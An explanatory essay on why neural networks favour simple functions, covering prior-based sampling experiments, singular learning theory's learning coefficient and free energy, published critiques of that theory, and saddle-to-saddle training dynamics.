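Suppose P(f) is proportional to 2^(−αK(f)), where α sets the strength of the bias. The total probability of all functions with complexity K is then

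P(K) ∝ 2^K · 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K).

At α = 1 the two exponentials cancel, so every level of complexity is equally likely. Zipf's law corresponds to this case if the most probable functions are also the simplest, because a function of complexity K then has a rank of about 2^K and a probability of about 2^(−K)/89.

A slightly weaker bias gives a very different result. At α = 0.9, any single function of complexity 20 is still 2⁹⁰ (about 10²⁷) times as probable as one of complexity 120, but a random draw is about 1,000 times more likely to produce a function of complexity 120 than one of complexity 20.

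We can use the same arithmetic to estimate when a network will generalise, if training picks among the functions that fit the data in proportion to P(f). Suppose the target function has complexity 30 and the training set contains 64 of the 128 inputs. A function unrelated to the target matches all 64 labels with probability 2⁻⁶⁴, so of the roughly 2^K functions of complexity K, about 2^(K−64) fit by chance. At α = 1 each has a weight of 2^(−K), so the chance fits have a total weight of 2⁻⁶⁴ at each level of complexity and 2⁻⁵⁷ across all 128 levels. The target's weight is 2⁻³⁰, more than 100 million times larger.

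At α = ½ the target's weight is 2⁻¹⁵. There are 2⁶⁴ lucky fits of complexity 128, each with weight 2⁻⁶⁴, so their total weight is 1, more than 30,000 times the target's. More data can make up for a weaker bias, because each additional example halves the number of lucky fits. Even with the stronger bias of α = 1, the lucky fits outweigh a target of more than 57 bits. This calculation leaves out functions that differ from the target on only a few inputs. Those often fit the training data too, but they also get most of the test inputs right.

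### Weakening the bias on purpose

Sampling shows that networks are biased towards simple functions, but they could still generalise because of some other property. Testing this requires changing the bias and seeing whether generalisation changes with it, which is difficult with ReLU networks because their bias is so stable. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the 2025 journal version of a preprint by Mingard, Rees and colleagues, instead uses tanh networks, in which the standard deviation of the random weights, σ_w, controls the strength of the bias.

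When σ_w is small, each layer of a deep tanh network makes the signals from different inputs more alike, until the network gives nearly the same output for all of them. When σ_w is large, the network is in the chaotic regime, where many neurons saturate near −1 or 1 and small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until the outputs are almost unrelated. In their preprint, Mingard and colleagues work out the limit where the width, the depth and σ_w all go to infinity. The outputs on different inputs then become independent coin flips, so every function has the same probability and the bias toward simple functions disappears.

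The networks in their experiments had seven binary inputs and ten hidden layers of 40 tanh neurons. In 100 million draws, P(K) was nearly flat at σ_w = 1, as in the α = 1 case above. At σ_w = 8, they estimated that the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but there were so many more complex functions that most draws were complex.

Mingard and colleagues then trained networks from both starting distributions until the networks fitted half of the inputs perfectly, and tested them on the other half. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points and for targets of different complexity. For comparison, they included a learner that picks uniformly at random among the functions that fit the first half.

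On simple targets, networks that started at σ_w = 1 had much lower test error than those that started at σ_w = 8. The σ_w = 1 networks most often ended at a function simpler than the target, whereas the σ_w = 8 networks typically overfit, ending at a function more complex than the target. The gap in test error shrank as the targets became more complex, and on very complex targets both did badly.

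The no-free-lunch theorems imply that every learner averages 50% error on unseen inputs across all 2¹²⁸ possible targets. A network that does better than chance on simple targets must therefore do worse than chance on others, though the shortfall on each can be tiny because complex targets are so numerous. The preprint reports that networks trained on parity sometimes did worse than guessing.

Simple targets in these tests also tend to be lopsided, with many more zeros than ones or the reverse, so a preference for lopsided outputs might explain the results. Valle Pérez and colleagues had checked this on a smaller ReLU network, using only targets with equal numbers of zeros and ones, and found that the test error still rose with the target's complexity.

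Mingard and colleagues also capped the complexity of the functions their learners could use. They trained on 100 of the 128 inputs and discarded every solution with complexity above a limit K_M. When K_M was below the target's complexity, the learners usually could not fit the training data. Test error was lowest when K_M equalled the target's complexity. Raising the limit further increased the uniform learner's error in a straight line. The classical bound on the test error for a finite class of functions H has the same form,

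error ≤ (ln|H| − ln δ) / m,

where m is the number of training examples and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The size of H grows exponentially with K_M, so its logarithm grows linearly. For the σ_w = 1 network, however, raising the limit hardly changed the error, because training rarely ended at the extra functions. In this experiment, limiting expressivity helped a learner with no simplicity bias but was almost unnecessary for a network with a strong one.

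Mingard and colleagues found a similar trend on images. When they trained fully connected tanh networks on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, test error rose with both σ_w and depth. For ten-layer networks, raising σ_w from 1 to 2 made random labellings of MNIST images much more complex, as measured by the critical sample ratio. The more strongly biased networks lost part of their advantage when a quarter or half of the MNIST training labels were corrupted. These networks are too large for the full Bayesian calculation that was possible with seven inputs, so the image results support the explanation less directly.

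In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one referee objected that nobody uses networks with seven binary inputs in practice and that the image experiments did not establish the general claim. Mingard and colleagues replied that a simplified model can capture the essence of a problem, as the Ising model does for magnetism. They also added a network with 128 binary inputs, which behaved similarly. The reply is reasonable if the goal is to explain why a network that can overfit often doesn't, since this already happens in the small network. A stronger objection is that changing σ_w changes both the prior and the starting point of training. The test is therefore fully convincing only if trained networks follow roughly the same distribution over functions as random networks that fit the data, which is a separate question.

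### The role of ReLU

The simplicity bias of ReLU networks barely changes with σ_w, largely because of ReLU's rescaling property. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies the output by a positive number. The output keeps its sign on every input, so the network computes the same binary function, and increasing σ_w doesn't change P(f). With bias terms, the effect of σ_w cancels only partly, because changing it changes the size of the weights relative to the biases. Tanh networks lack the rescaling property because larger weights saturate their neurons.

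Mingard and colleagues cite a proof that each added layer strengthens the bias towards lopsided functions in infinitely wide ReLU networks. But in tanh networks with large weights, added layers weaken the simplicity bias.

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) compared untrained networks that used a wider range of activation functions. They measured the complexity of the functions these networks computed in several ways, including how much high-frequency variation the functions contained and how well they compressed. ReLU networks produced simple functions across a wide range of weight sizes, but networks with activations such as tanh or sine produced more complex functions as the weights grew. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and layer normalisation also favoured simple functions. They concluded that neural networks have no inherent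 simplicity bias, and that one can build architectures that favour almost any level of complexity.

Random weights therefore produce simple functions in commonly used architectures, but not in all. ReLU is not essential, since the tanh networks at σ_w = 1 had nearly the same bias. The advantage of ReLU is that the weight scale does not have to be chosen carefully to get this bias.

### Whether symmetry causes the bias

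The network with two hidden layers of 40 neurons has (40!)², or about 7 × 10⁹⁵, equivalent orderings of its neurons. This redundancy does not explain why some functions are so common, because permutations cannot make one function more likely than another.

As with the four tanh neurons, we lose no functions by keeping only the settings in which each layer's neurons are in a fixed order, such as increasing bias. If the weights of all neurons in a layer come from the same distribution, every ordering is equally likely, so sampling only the ordered settings also gives the same P(f) as sampling all of them. Permutations multiply the number of settings by the same factor for simple and complex functions, so the factor cancels. The exceptions are settings with identical neurons, which random weights produce with probability zero. Sign flips in tanh networks cancel in the same way when the weight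 distribution is symmetric about zero.

The experiments with tanh networks lead to the same conclusion. Networks at σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8 have the same architecture, and so the same permutation and sign-flip symmetries, but their biases toward simple functions differ greatly.

Degenerate settings, where many weights can change with little or no effect on the function, are a more plausible cause. If a function needs only a few neurons, the others can have outgoing weights near zero and incoming weights that vary freely, so a relatively large volume of weight space computes something close to that function. The weights have much less freedom when the function needs every neuron. Singular learning theory makes this precise by relating the volume near a setting to its effective dimension. When the outputs are binary, functions can occupy large volumes even without exact degeneracy, as with the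 single neuron that outputs 0 whenever none of its seven weights is positive.

Degeneracy could also explain why the bias depends on σ_w, since a wider distribution puts less of its probability on weights near zero. But the complexity bound doesn't involve symmetry or degeneracy, and neither Valle Pérez and colleagues nor Mingard and colleagues measured the effective dimension of the networks they sampled. Their results are consistent with degeneracy causing the bias, but don't test that explanation.

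## How Bayesian free energy trades fit against effective dimension

Sumio Watanabe set out singular learning theory in a 2009 book. In this theory, each setting of the weights has a prior probability, which rises or falls according to how well those weights predict the data, with no gradient descent involved.

### The volume of near-optimal weights

Let L(θ) be the average loss of a network with parameters θ over the data distribution. The loss on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct output. If the outputs carry Gaussian noise of variance one, this loss is half the squared error plus a constant. Suppose θ* has the lowest loss in its neighbourhood. The excess loss of a nearby parameter setting θ is K(θ) = L(θ) − L(θ*), and V(ε) is the volume of nearby settings whose excess loss is at most ε.

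With one weight and excess loss K = θ², the excess loss is at most ε when |θ| ≤ √ε, so V(ε) = 2√ε. With d weights and a loss that curves upwards in every direction, each direction contributes a factor of √ε, so V(ε) is proportional to ε^(d/2). If one of the d weights has no effect on the loss, it contributes no such factor, and the exponent falls to (d − 1)/2. If a single weight has K = θ⁴, the minimum is flatter than a parabola and V(ε) = 2ε^(1/4), so this weight adds half as much to the exponent as one with quadratic loss.

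The same pattern holds for any analytic loss, meaning one that equals a convergent power series around each point. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, state the general law as

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln 1/ε)^(m−1) for small ε.

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. An ordinary minimum has λ = d/2 and m = 1. Degeneracy makes λ smaller, so 2λ serves as a count of effective parameters. When ε shrinks by a factor of 100, the volume shrinks by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰ if λ = 50, but only by 10²⁰ if λ = 10.

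In the network f(x) = uvx, a degenerate minimum lowers λ. If the true relation is y = x plus noise, the excess loss is proportional to (uv − 1)², which is zero everywhere on the curve uv = 1. The weights with excess loss below ε form a strip around this curve. Within any bounded region, the strip's width is proportional to √ε and its length hardly depends on ε, so its volume is proportional to √ε and λ = 1/2. An ordinary minimum with two weights would have λ = 1.

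If the true output is always zero, the excess loss is proportional to u²v², and the flat set consists of the two axes, which cross at the origin. This crossing is a singularity, a point where the flat set has no well-defined tangent. For K = u²v² and weights between −1 and 1, the near-optimal volume is 4√ε · (1 + ½ ln 1/ε). The coefficient is still 1/2, but the multiplicity is now 2. The extra logarithm comes from the area around the crossing. At ε = 10⁻⁶, the small square where both weights are below 0.1 in size covers 1% of the weight space but contains about 42% of the near-optimal volume.

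### From volume to free energy

A Bayesian model assigns a probability to n training outputs by averaging, over the prior, the probability that each setting of the weights assigns to them. The free energy F is the negative logarithm of this average.

Apart from random fluctuations in the training sample, which Watanabe's proof takes into account, a setting with excess loss K contributes e^(−nL) · e^(−nK) to the average, where L is the loss at the minimum. Settings with K well above 1/n contribute almost nothing, and settings with K below 1/n contribute nearly in full. The average is therefore roughly e^(−nL) times the volume V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives

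F ≈ nL + λ ln n.

The first term measures misfit and the second penalizes complexity. The formula leaves out a smaller term, −(m − 1) ln ln n, and terms that stay bounded as n grows. The choice of prior affects only these bounded terms, provided the prior gives some probability to the weights around the minimum.

For an ordinary minimum, λ = d/2 and the formula becomes nL + (d/2) ln n. This is half the usual Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians use to compare models with different numbers of parameters. The criterion is too strict for neural networks because it includes a penalty for every parameter, even those that have no effect.

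The free energy also determines how well the model predicts. Adding one more example increases F by the model's expected loss on that example, which is

L + λ ln(n + 1) − λ ln n ≈ L + λ/n.

The expected excess loss on new data is therefore about λ/n. With 10,000 examples, it is 0.005 for λ = 50 and 0.001 for λ = 10, whatever the total number of parameters. This result applies to a Bayesian predictor, which averages the outputs of all plausible networks instead of using a single trained one.

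### Choosing between regions

A network's weight space contains many regions, each with its own lowest loss and its own λ. The total probability of the data is the sum of the regions' contributions, and the region with the lowest nL + λ ln n usually dominates the sum.

Suppose region A has λ = 10 and region B has λ = 50, but the lowest loss in A is 0.01 higher than in B. Compared with B, the free energy of A then has a misfit term that is 0.01n larger and a complexity term that is 40 ln n smaller.

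| Examples (n) | Extra misfit of A (0.01n) | Extra complexity penalty of B (40 ln n) | Preferred region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 276 | A |
| 10,000 | 100 | 368 | A |
| 42,000 | 420 | 426 | A |
| 43,500 | 435 | 427 | B |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 461 | B |

The two regions have equal free energy at about n = 42,600. The odds between them are the exponential of the difference in free energy, so the preference switches quickly. At 42,000 examples the odds are more than 300 to 1 in favour of A, and at 43,500 they are more than 2,000 to 1 in favour of B. Singular learning theory calls such a sudden switch a phase transition, by analogy with physics. The formula leaves out bounded terms, and each unit of difference in those terms between the regions moves the threshold by about 110 examples.

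More data shift the balance towards more complex regions if they have a lower loss. The misfit grows in proportion to n and the penalty only as ln n, so a region with a higher loss and a lower λ can lose its advantage as n grows but cannot regain it. This is different from overfitting, because L is the loss over the whole data distribution and a region cannot lower it by memorising noise. When two regions have the same loss, more data strengthen the preference for the simpler one. With the same two coefficients but equal losses, the odds in favour of A would grow as n⁴⁰.

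In a figure caption in *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, Hoogland writes that "the relevant singularity becomes progressively simpler with more data." This agrees with the calculation. He associates complex singularities with fewer effective parameters and simpler functions, so a simpler singularity has a higher λ. The caption would be wrong only if "simpler" referred to the function.

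The region with the lowest free energy does not always predict best. By the λ/n rule, the expected loss, measured from B's minimum, is 0.01 + 10/n in A and 50/n in B. B predicts better beyond 4,000 examples, but Bayesian selection favours A until about 42,600. This is because the free energy adds up the losses on all the examples so far, and B needs many examples to make up for its poor early predictions. Bayesian selection balances fit against effective dimension, as Hoogland claims, but here it keeps the simpler region for longer than is best for prediction.

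### The coefficient in small networks

Mathematicians know λ exactly for only a few kinds of network. One is the linear network f(x) = W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are square matrices. If they are 2 × 2, the network has eight weights. If the target is an invertible matrix A, then W₂W₁ = A gives four independent equations, so λ = 4/2 = 2.

If the target is zero, setting W₁ = 0 also imposes four equations and leaves W₂ free, but there is a larger flat set. W₁ can have rank one, which leaves it three free dimensions, and W₂ can be any matrix that sends the output direction of W₁ to zero, which leaves two more. Five of the eight dimensions are then free, so λ = 3/2. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that a region's coefficient is the smallest local value within it, so 3/2 is the correct value for the zero target. The same network therefore has a lower coefficient for a simpler target.

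Bounds can fail to account for this kind of flat set. For d × d matrices and a zero target, a general bound in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives d²/2, but the exact value for even d is 3d²/8. The bound matches the known value for tanh networks with one input.

The reduction is much larger for a tanh network that learns the zero function. Take H hidden neurons with one input, one output and no biases, so that f(x) = Σ aₕ tanh(bₕx). Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, quotes the exact result

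λ = (H + s² + s) / (4s + 2), where s is √H rounded down.

For H = 128 this is about 5.65. The network has 256 weights, so an ordinary minimum would have λ = 128.

Watanabe's argument for an upper bound explains why λ is so small. The settings in which every incoming weight bₕ is at most n^(−t), for some small positive t, make up a fraction of about n^(−Ht) of the prior, so restricting attention to them adds Ht ln n to the free energy. With weights this small, the power series tanh(z) = z − z³/3 + … makes the network's output almost a combination of x, x³, x⁵ and so on, with rapidly shrinking coefficients. Powers whose contribution to the loss is below 1/n add nothing to the free energy. When H is large, the remaining powers add about ln n/(16t) in total. The sum Ht + 1/(16t) is smallest at t = 1/(4√H), where it equals √H/2, or 5.66 for 128 neurons.

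Watanabe extends the bound to several inputs and outputs, and compares a network that learns all its weights with one that fixes its incoming weights at random values and learns only the outgoing ones. Both have 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden neurons. The network with fixed incoming weights learns a million weights. It has no singularities or phase transitions, and its λ is half the number of weights it learns, so its expected excess loss is about 500,000/n. The network that learns all its weights has two million of them, but its expected excess loss is at most about 13,737/n. The comparison assumes that the target is zero and that there are many more examples than hidden neurons. A target that needs many neurons would leave less freedom in the weights.

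### Estimates in trained networks

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced a version of λ for a single trained network. It applies the volume law only to weights near the trained setting θ*. To estimate it, researchers draw random weights around θ* with probability proportional to

exp(−nβLₙ(θ) − (κ/2)‖θ − θ*‖²),

where Lₙ is the training loss, β controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss, and κ keeps the samples close to θ*. The estimate is

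λ̂ = nβ · [average of Lₙ(θ) over the samples − Lₙ(θ*)].

This works because, if the volume grows as ε^λ, the average excess loss of such samples is λ/(nβ). In practice the samples come from gradient steps with added noise, known as stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) notes that these steps need many passes through the data to converge, and proposes an estimate of local volume that needs less computation.

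Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, applied the estimator to linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a hidden layer of width r. If the target has rank r, the theoretical learning coefficient is 100r − 0.5r². The estimates followed the curve 87.3r − 0.43r², whose coefficients are both about 13% too small.

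The estimates for polynomials were also too low. A polynomial of degree d has d + 1 coefficients, and changing any of them changes the function, so λ should be about d/2. Lakkapragada tested degrees up to 1,000 on 500 samples with inputs in [−1, 1] or a narrower interval, and the narrower intervals gave lower estimates. A likely reason for the low estimates is that high powers of numbers between −1 and 1 are tiny, so their coefficients hardly affect the loss. Also, 500 samples cannot determine 1,001 coefficients. The estimator counts nearly flat directions as flat, even when they are not exactly degenerate. Lakkapragada instead suggests that different polynomials can agree on a short interval, which would create singularities, but two polynomials that agree on a whole interval are identical.

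The exact λ of a large language model is unknown, so researchers need some independent check on the estimates. Urdshals and colleagues used compression. Describing a setting of the weights precisely enough for n examples means picking out a region of volume V(1/n), which takes about λ ln n units of information. They argue that if one rounds each of the d weights to evenly spaced values and accepts an increase of ε in the loss, the number of bits needed per weight is about

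(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε).

Urdshals and colleagues tested this on saved training checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For each checkpoint they found the smallest number of rounding intervals that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. Over much of training, this number rose linearly with the estimated coefficient (R² = 0.98), although they left some checkpoints out of the fits. The formula predicts that the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of intervals, should rise linearly, so the result supports the general relationship better than the exact formula. They warn that the estimates depend on the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values.

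The estimated coefficient rose as training continued. It also rises in the move from A to B, although the theory is about increasing the number of examples, not the number of training steps.

Tests of phase transitions have given weaker results. Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks to add numbers modulo 53, and 168 grokked, meaning they first memorised the training examples and generalised only much later. By analogy with chemical reaction rates, Lakkapragada hypothesised that the logarithm of the delay depends linearly on the change in free energy. The slope had the expected sign, but the fit was poor. In a second test, on 60 very small networks that pass through several transitions, even the sign of the slope depended on the method used to detect the transitions. The analogy is also incomplete, because the rate of a chemical reaction depends on the energy barrier between reactants and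 products, and there is no established method for estimating such a barrier between two regions of weight space.

### Whether a low coefficient explains generalisation

Joar Skalse, in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise. The theory shows that Bayesian learning favours a low λ, but whether a low λ goes with a simple function depends on the parameter-function map. His example is a degree-four polynomial in which the coefficient of xᵏ is a product of k + 1 weights, 15 in total. The only data point is (1, 1). Both the constant function 1 and x⁴ fit it, and Skalse claims that x⁴ has the lower λ because more weight changes leave it unchanged.

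The example does not quite work, because both functions have λ = 5/2. Each of the five coefficients contributes 1/2 to λ, whether its target is 0 or 1. The multiplicity favours the constant function, because a product of five weights can be zero in more ways than it can be one.

A model with a single weight t, f(x) = (1 + t³)x², supports the same objection. It computes x² at t = 0, where the excess loss grows as t⁶ and λ = 1/6. It computes the zero function at t = −1, where the excess loss grows as (t + 1)² and λ = 1/2. The more complicated function therefore has the lower coefficient. Daniel Murfet, who works on singular learning theory, agreed in the discussion under the post that such models exist, but replied that λ measures how much it takes to refine weights that are already almost right, not the length of the shortest program for a function.

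Skalse also argues that classical theory already explains generalisation with unlimited data, and that the puzzle is why networks generalise from so little. Mingard and colleagues' experiments with tanh networks support this view, since networks with σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8 generalised very differently from 64 examples. Both weight distributions give some probability to every region of weight space, so λ is the same under both, and the difference must come from terms that the free-energy formula leaves out. When outputs are binary and noiseless, the weights that compute a function can occupy a region of positive volume. All such functions have λ = 0 and differ only in the constant c.

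Murfet separated two questions. One is how a model with more parameters than examples can generalise at all, and he thinks the theory comes close to answering it. The other is why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data, and he agreed that the theory does not yet explain this. He argued that it does reduce the problem, because the expected loss of a single network drawn from the Bayesian posterior (the distribution over weights after seeing the data) is

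L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is roughly the lowest achievable loss and ν, the singular fluctuation, reflects how much the plausible networks differ in their fit to individual examples. The remaining question is why all three quantities are small for neural networks on natural data. Skalse accepted that this reduction is not trivial, but considers the parameter-function map a more promising place to look for the answer.

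Liam Carroll, who had written an introduction to the theory, called the polynomial example pathological and expected λ to track description length reasonably well in practice. Skalse agreed that this is probably true of neural networks, but argued that it is an additional assumption that the theorems do not prove. This is a fair criticism of the claim that singular learning theory by itself explains generalisation, and Murfet largely conceded it.

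### Finite data and near-degeneracy

Dmitry Vaintrob raises a different objection in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*. He argues that exact singularities do not determine the volume of low-loss weights at realistic amounts of data. He does accept that this volume governs Bayesian generalisation, and that λ̂ usefully measures it at a given scale.

His example is also a tanh network with 128 hidden neurons that learns the zero function. He writes its output as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a standard family with one member of each degree, so that the loss becomes a sum of squared coefficients. For tanh, these coefficients shrink quickly as the degree rises. With n examples, a polynomial has no noticeable effect if its squared coefficient is well below 1/n, and the number of polynomials that still matter grows only as (ln n)². The effective value of λ should therefore grow at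 this rate until it reaches its limit. His sampling experiment agreed with this, although he warns that such sampling is error-prone. He concludes that the limit applies only to astronomically large datasets.

His post gave this limit as λ = 64, which he got by setting all 128 outgoing weights to zero. That calculation overlooks larger flat sets, as in the 2 × 2 matrix example. Benjamin Gerraty, a doctoral student who works on the theory, pointed out the error, and so did Watanabe by email. The correct value, about 5.65, is much closer to what one would measure at moderate n, so Vaintrob's original estimate of the data required no longer holds. In the comments on *Learning zero*, he accepted the correction but maintained that the main problem remains.

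Watanabe's upper-bound argument suggests that Vaintrob is right about this network. The best value of t for 128 neurons is about 1/45, so the argument restricts the incoming weights to a size of n^(−1/45). This size is 0.74 with a million examples, which hardly restricts the weights, and it falls to 0.1 only with 10⁴⁵ examples. The limiting formula can therefore be accurate for this network only with far more data than anyone has.

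Other networks may need less data to reach the limit. Gerraty replied that in linear networks, and in some ReLU networks, λ does not depend on width once the network is wide enough, so the data required need not grow with width either. Vaintrob agreed about linear networks. Hoogland had already argued more generally in his essay that a few trillion tokens are much closer to infinity than to zero, and that physicists have long used such limits successfully. His argument is a reason to try the formula, but its accuracy for a particular network still needs checking.

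In an earlier post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob compared the theory to the harmonic oscillator in physics, which describes many systems near a limit but not everywhere. His objection does not undermine the trade-off between fit and volume, because the step from the data's probability to e^(−nL) · V(1/n) does not require the volume to follow a power law. It does change the meaning of effective dimension, which at finite n includes nearly flat directions and can rise as more data make smaller effects visible. The low estimates for polynomials are consistent with this description.

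### Bayesian inference and SGD

Even an accurate free energy describes only a Bayesian learner, which takes the whole weight space into account. SGD follows one path from one starting point, so it may never reach the region with the lowest free energy, or may take too long to get there. Symmetric states are an extreme case, because gradient descent cannot leave them even when other regions have much lower free energy.

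Hoogland thinks the theory might extend to any process that lowers the free energy, but nobody has shown that SGD does this. Skalse, despite his other criticisms, doesn't regard this as a serious problem, because he considers SGD empirically similar to Bayesian sampling. A commenter on his post disagreed, arguing that networks sometimes memorise modular addition even though a general solution is available, and that this can only be explained if SGD and Bayesian sampling are very different. Skalse replied that the memorising solution also has some posterior probability, so a Bayesian learner would sometimes find it too. Settling the question requires comparing how often each method finds each function.

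## How training is drawn towards symmetric, low-capacity states

If gradient training favours low-capacity states, it must do so because of the slope of the loss or the noise that mini-batches add to it. The slope is weak near a symmetric state, so training that starts nearby leaves slowly. Weight decay and mini-batch noise can have a stronger effect by pulling the weights into such a state.

### Why escape is slow

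Let s be the distance from a symmetric state in a direction that the symmetry reverses. As with two nearly identical neurons, the odd powers of s cancel:

L(s) = L(0) − (c/2)s² + …

If c is positive, the symmetric state is a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in at least one direction. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, ds/dt = cs. The distance s grows as s₀e^(ct) and reaches 1 after a time of about ln(1/s₀)/c, but if s₀ is exactly 0, it stays at 0.

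The network f(x) = uvx has a symmetric state at u = v = 0, because reversing the signs of both weights leaves their product unchanged. Take the loss (uv − w*)²/2, where w* is the slope that the network has to learn, or the strength of the feature. Gradient flow gives

du/dt = (w* − uv)v and dv/dt = (w* − uv)u.

Weights that start equal stay equal, and their product w = uv then follows

dw/dt = 2w(w* − w).

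While w is small it grows in proportion to its own size, and it levels off at w*. Starting from w₀, the network has learned half of the feature at time

t = ln(w*/w₀ − 1) / (2w*).

With w₀ = 10⁻⁶, learning half of a feature takes until t ≈ 6.9 if its strength is 1 and t ≈ 58 if its strength is 0.1. A single-weight model, f(x) = wx, doesn't have this symmetry. It follows dw/dt = w* − w, so it learns half of either feature by t ≈ 0.69.

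A network with one pair of weights per feature therefore learns the features one after the other. The loss in the table is summed over the two features.

| Time | Strong feature (w* = 1) | Weak feature (w* = 0.1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.505 |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.000003 | 0.484 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.000007 | 0.005 |
| 40 | 1.000 | 0.003 | 0.0047 |
| 58 | 1.000 | 0.052 | 0.0011 |
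| 80 | 1.000 | 0.099 | below 0.0001 |

From t = 10 to t = 40 the loss hardly changes, and the network computes almost the same function as one with a single pair of weights.

The steps depend on the initial weights. With u = 10 and v = 0 in each pair, the network also starts as the zero function, but dw/dt = (u² + v²)(w* − w), and u² + v² is at least 100 throughout. The network learns half of each feature by t ≈ 0.007, with no delay for the weak one.

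### Saddle-to-saddle learning

Researchers call this pattern of plateaus and sudden drops saddle-to-saddle learning. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) traces the idea to deep linear networks. It also recounts a proposed link with generalisation, in which a learner that starts with simple functions and adds complexity only when necessary may stop at a simple function that fits the data. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) sets out to describe every saddle and jump time for networks like the one in the table, which have a separate product of weights for each input.

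Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, offer a common explanation of simplicity bias in fully connected, convolutional and attention networks. When a one-neuron network reaches its lowest loss, its gradient is zero. A wider network can compute the same function, for instance by setting the weights of its extra neurons to zero, and Zhang et al. prove that its gradient is then zero too. Under mild conditions this point is a saddle, because the wider network can still improve. They also prove that neurons with zero weights, and ReLU neurons with proportional weights, stay that way under gradient flow, just as identical neurons do. A wide network can therefore move from a one-neuron saddle to a two-neuron saddle while acting as if it had only two neurons.

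Complexity here means the number of effective units, which is the rank in a linear network, the number of kinks in a ReLU network, the number of kernels in a convolutional network, and the number of heads in an attention model. In examples from six architectures, training first stalled at a function that needs one unit and then converged to one that needs two.

These theorems show that such paths exist, but not that training follows them. Training follows them only if one unit or direction grows much faster than the rest. In two-layer linear networks, the data can cause this. If the initial weights have size ε and the two strongest features have strengths s₁ and s₂, then by the time the weights for the first reach order 1, those for the second have reached only about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁). In the table, ε = 10⁻³ and s₂/s₁ = 0.1, so the second feature's weights have reached about 0.002. If s₂/s₁ were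 0.9, they would have reached about 0.5, and the two steps would merge.

In networks that are quadratic in their incoming weights, such as linear attention, the difference comes from the starting weights instead. A unit's growth rate is roughly proportional to the square of its size. If one unit starts twice as large as another, the smaller has only about doubled by the time the larger has grown many times over. Zhang, Saxe and Latham call their explanation of how training comes to follow these paths heuristic.

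Depth can lengthen the first plateau by orders of magnitude. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) studies networks with smooth activations in which the first r layers start with weights of size ε and the others start at ordinary size. The time to escape the plateau does not depend on ε when r = 1, grows as ln(1/ε) when r = 2, and grows as ε^(−(r−2)) when r is 3 or more. It is also inversely proportional to the strength of the linear correlation between inputs and targets. For example, in a chain of single weights with a correlation of 1, weights that start at 0.001 reach 0.1 after about 5 units of time with two layers that start small, 990 with three and 500,000 with four. For each r from 1 to 6, Rawal and DeWeese fitted one constant at a single value of ε and then closely predicted the escape times at other values.

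Their results also show that networks don't always learn one feature at a time. A network with a single output starts learning all the target's features together as it leaves the first saddle, in proportions that the target and the inputs fix in advance. This is because the network is almost linear when its weights are near zero, and a linear map to one output has rank one however many features it combines. The network learns the two features in the table separately only because they share no weights.

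*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves that the best direction of escape from zero is close to low rank in the deeper layers. In layer ℓ, the largest singular value (the factor by which the weight matrix stretches its most amplified direction) is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other. This factor is 2 in layer 16, so the bias is mild. Bantzis and colleagues suggest that training then visits saddles of increasing rank, but do not prove it. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes the same gap, with proofs for linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on particular data, but none for the whole course of training in deeper networks.

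In a 2025 paper, Ziyin and colleagues looked directly for a link between symmetry and rapid learning. They trained a fully connected network to imitate another network, starting from such small weights that all its neurons were nearly identical. They recorded a symmetry as broken when the distance between a pair of neurons passed a threshold. Symmetries broke during the periods of rapid learning, and the loss stayed flat while none broke. This supports their hypothesis that training moves from one symmetric state to another, although it shows only that symmetry breaking and rapid learning happen together.

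Slow escape by itself only delays complexity. If training in the example continues past t = 80, the network learns both features almost completely. Slow escape affects the final function only if training ends before the network escapes, because time runs out or a simple function already fits the data. Slow escape can also do harm. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) finds that one form of linear attention learns the main directions of its input data from largest to smallest, and notes that training may appear to have converged at a saddle before the network learns the more complex features.

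### How weight decay makes a symmetric state stable

Add the penalty (γ/2)(u² + v²) to the loss of the network f(x) = uvx. The factor of ½ makes γ the rate at which the penalty shrinks each weight. With u = v, the product now follows

dw/dt = 2w(w* − γ − w).

A small product still grows if w* is greater than γ, and it levels off at w* − γ. If w* is less than γ, the product shrinks to zero. The final value is therefore

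w = max(0, w* − γ).

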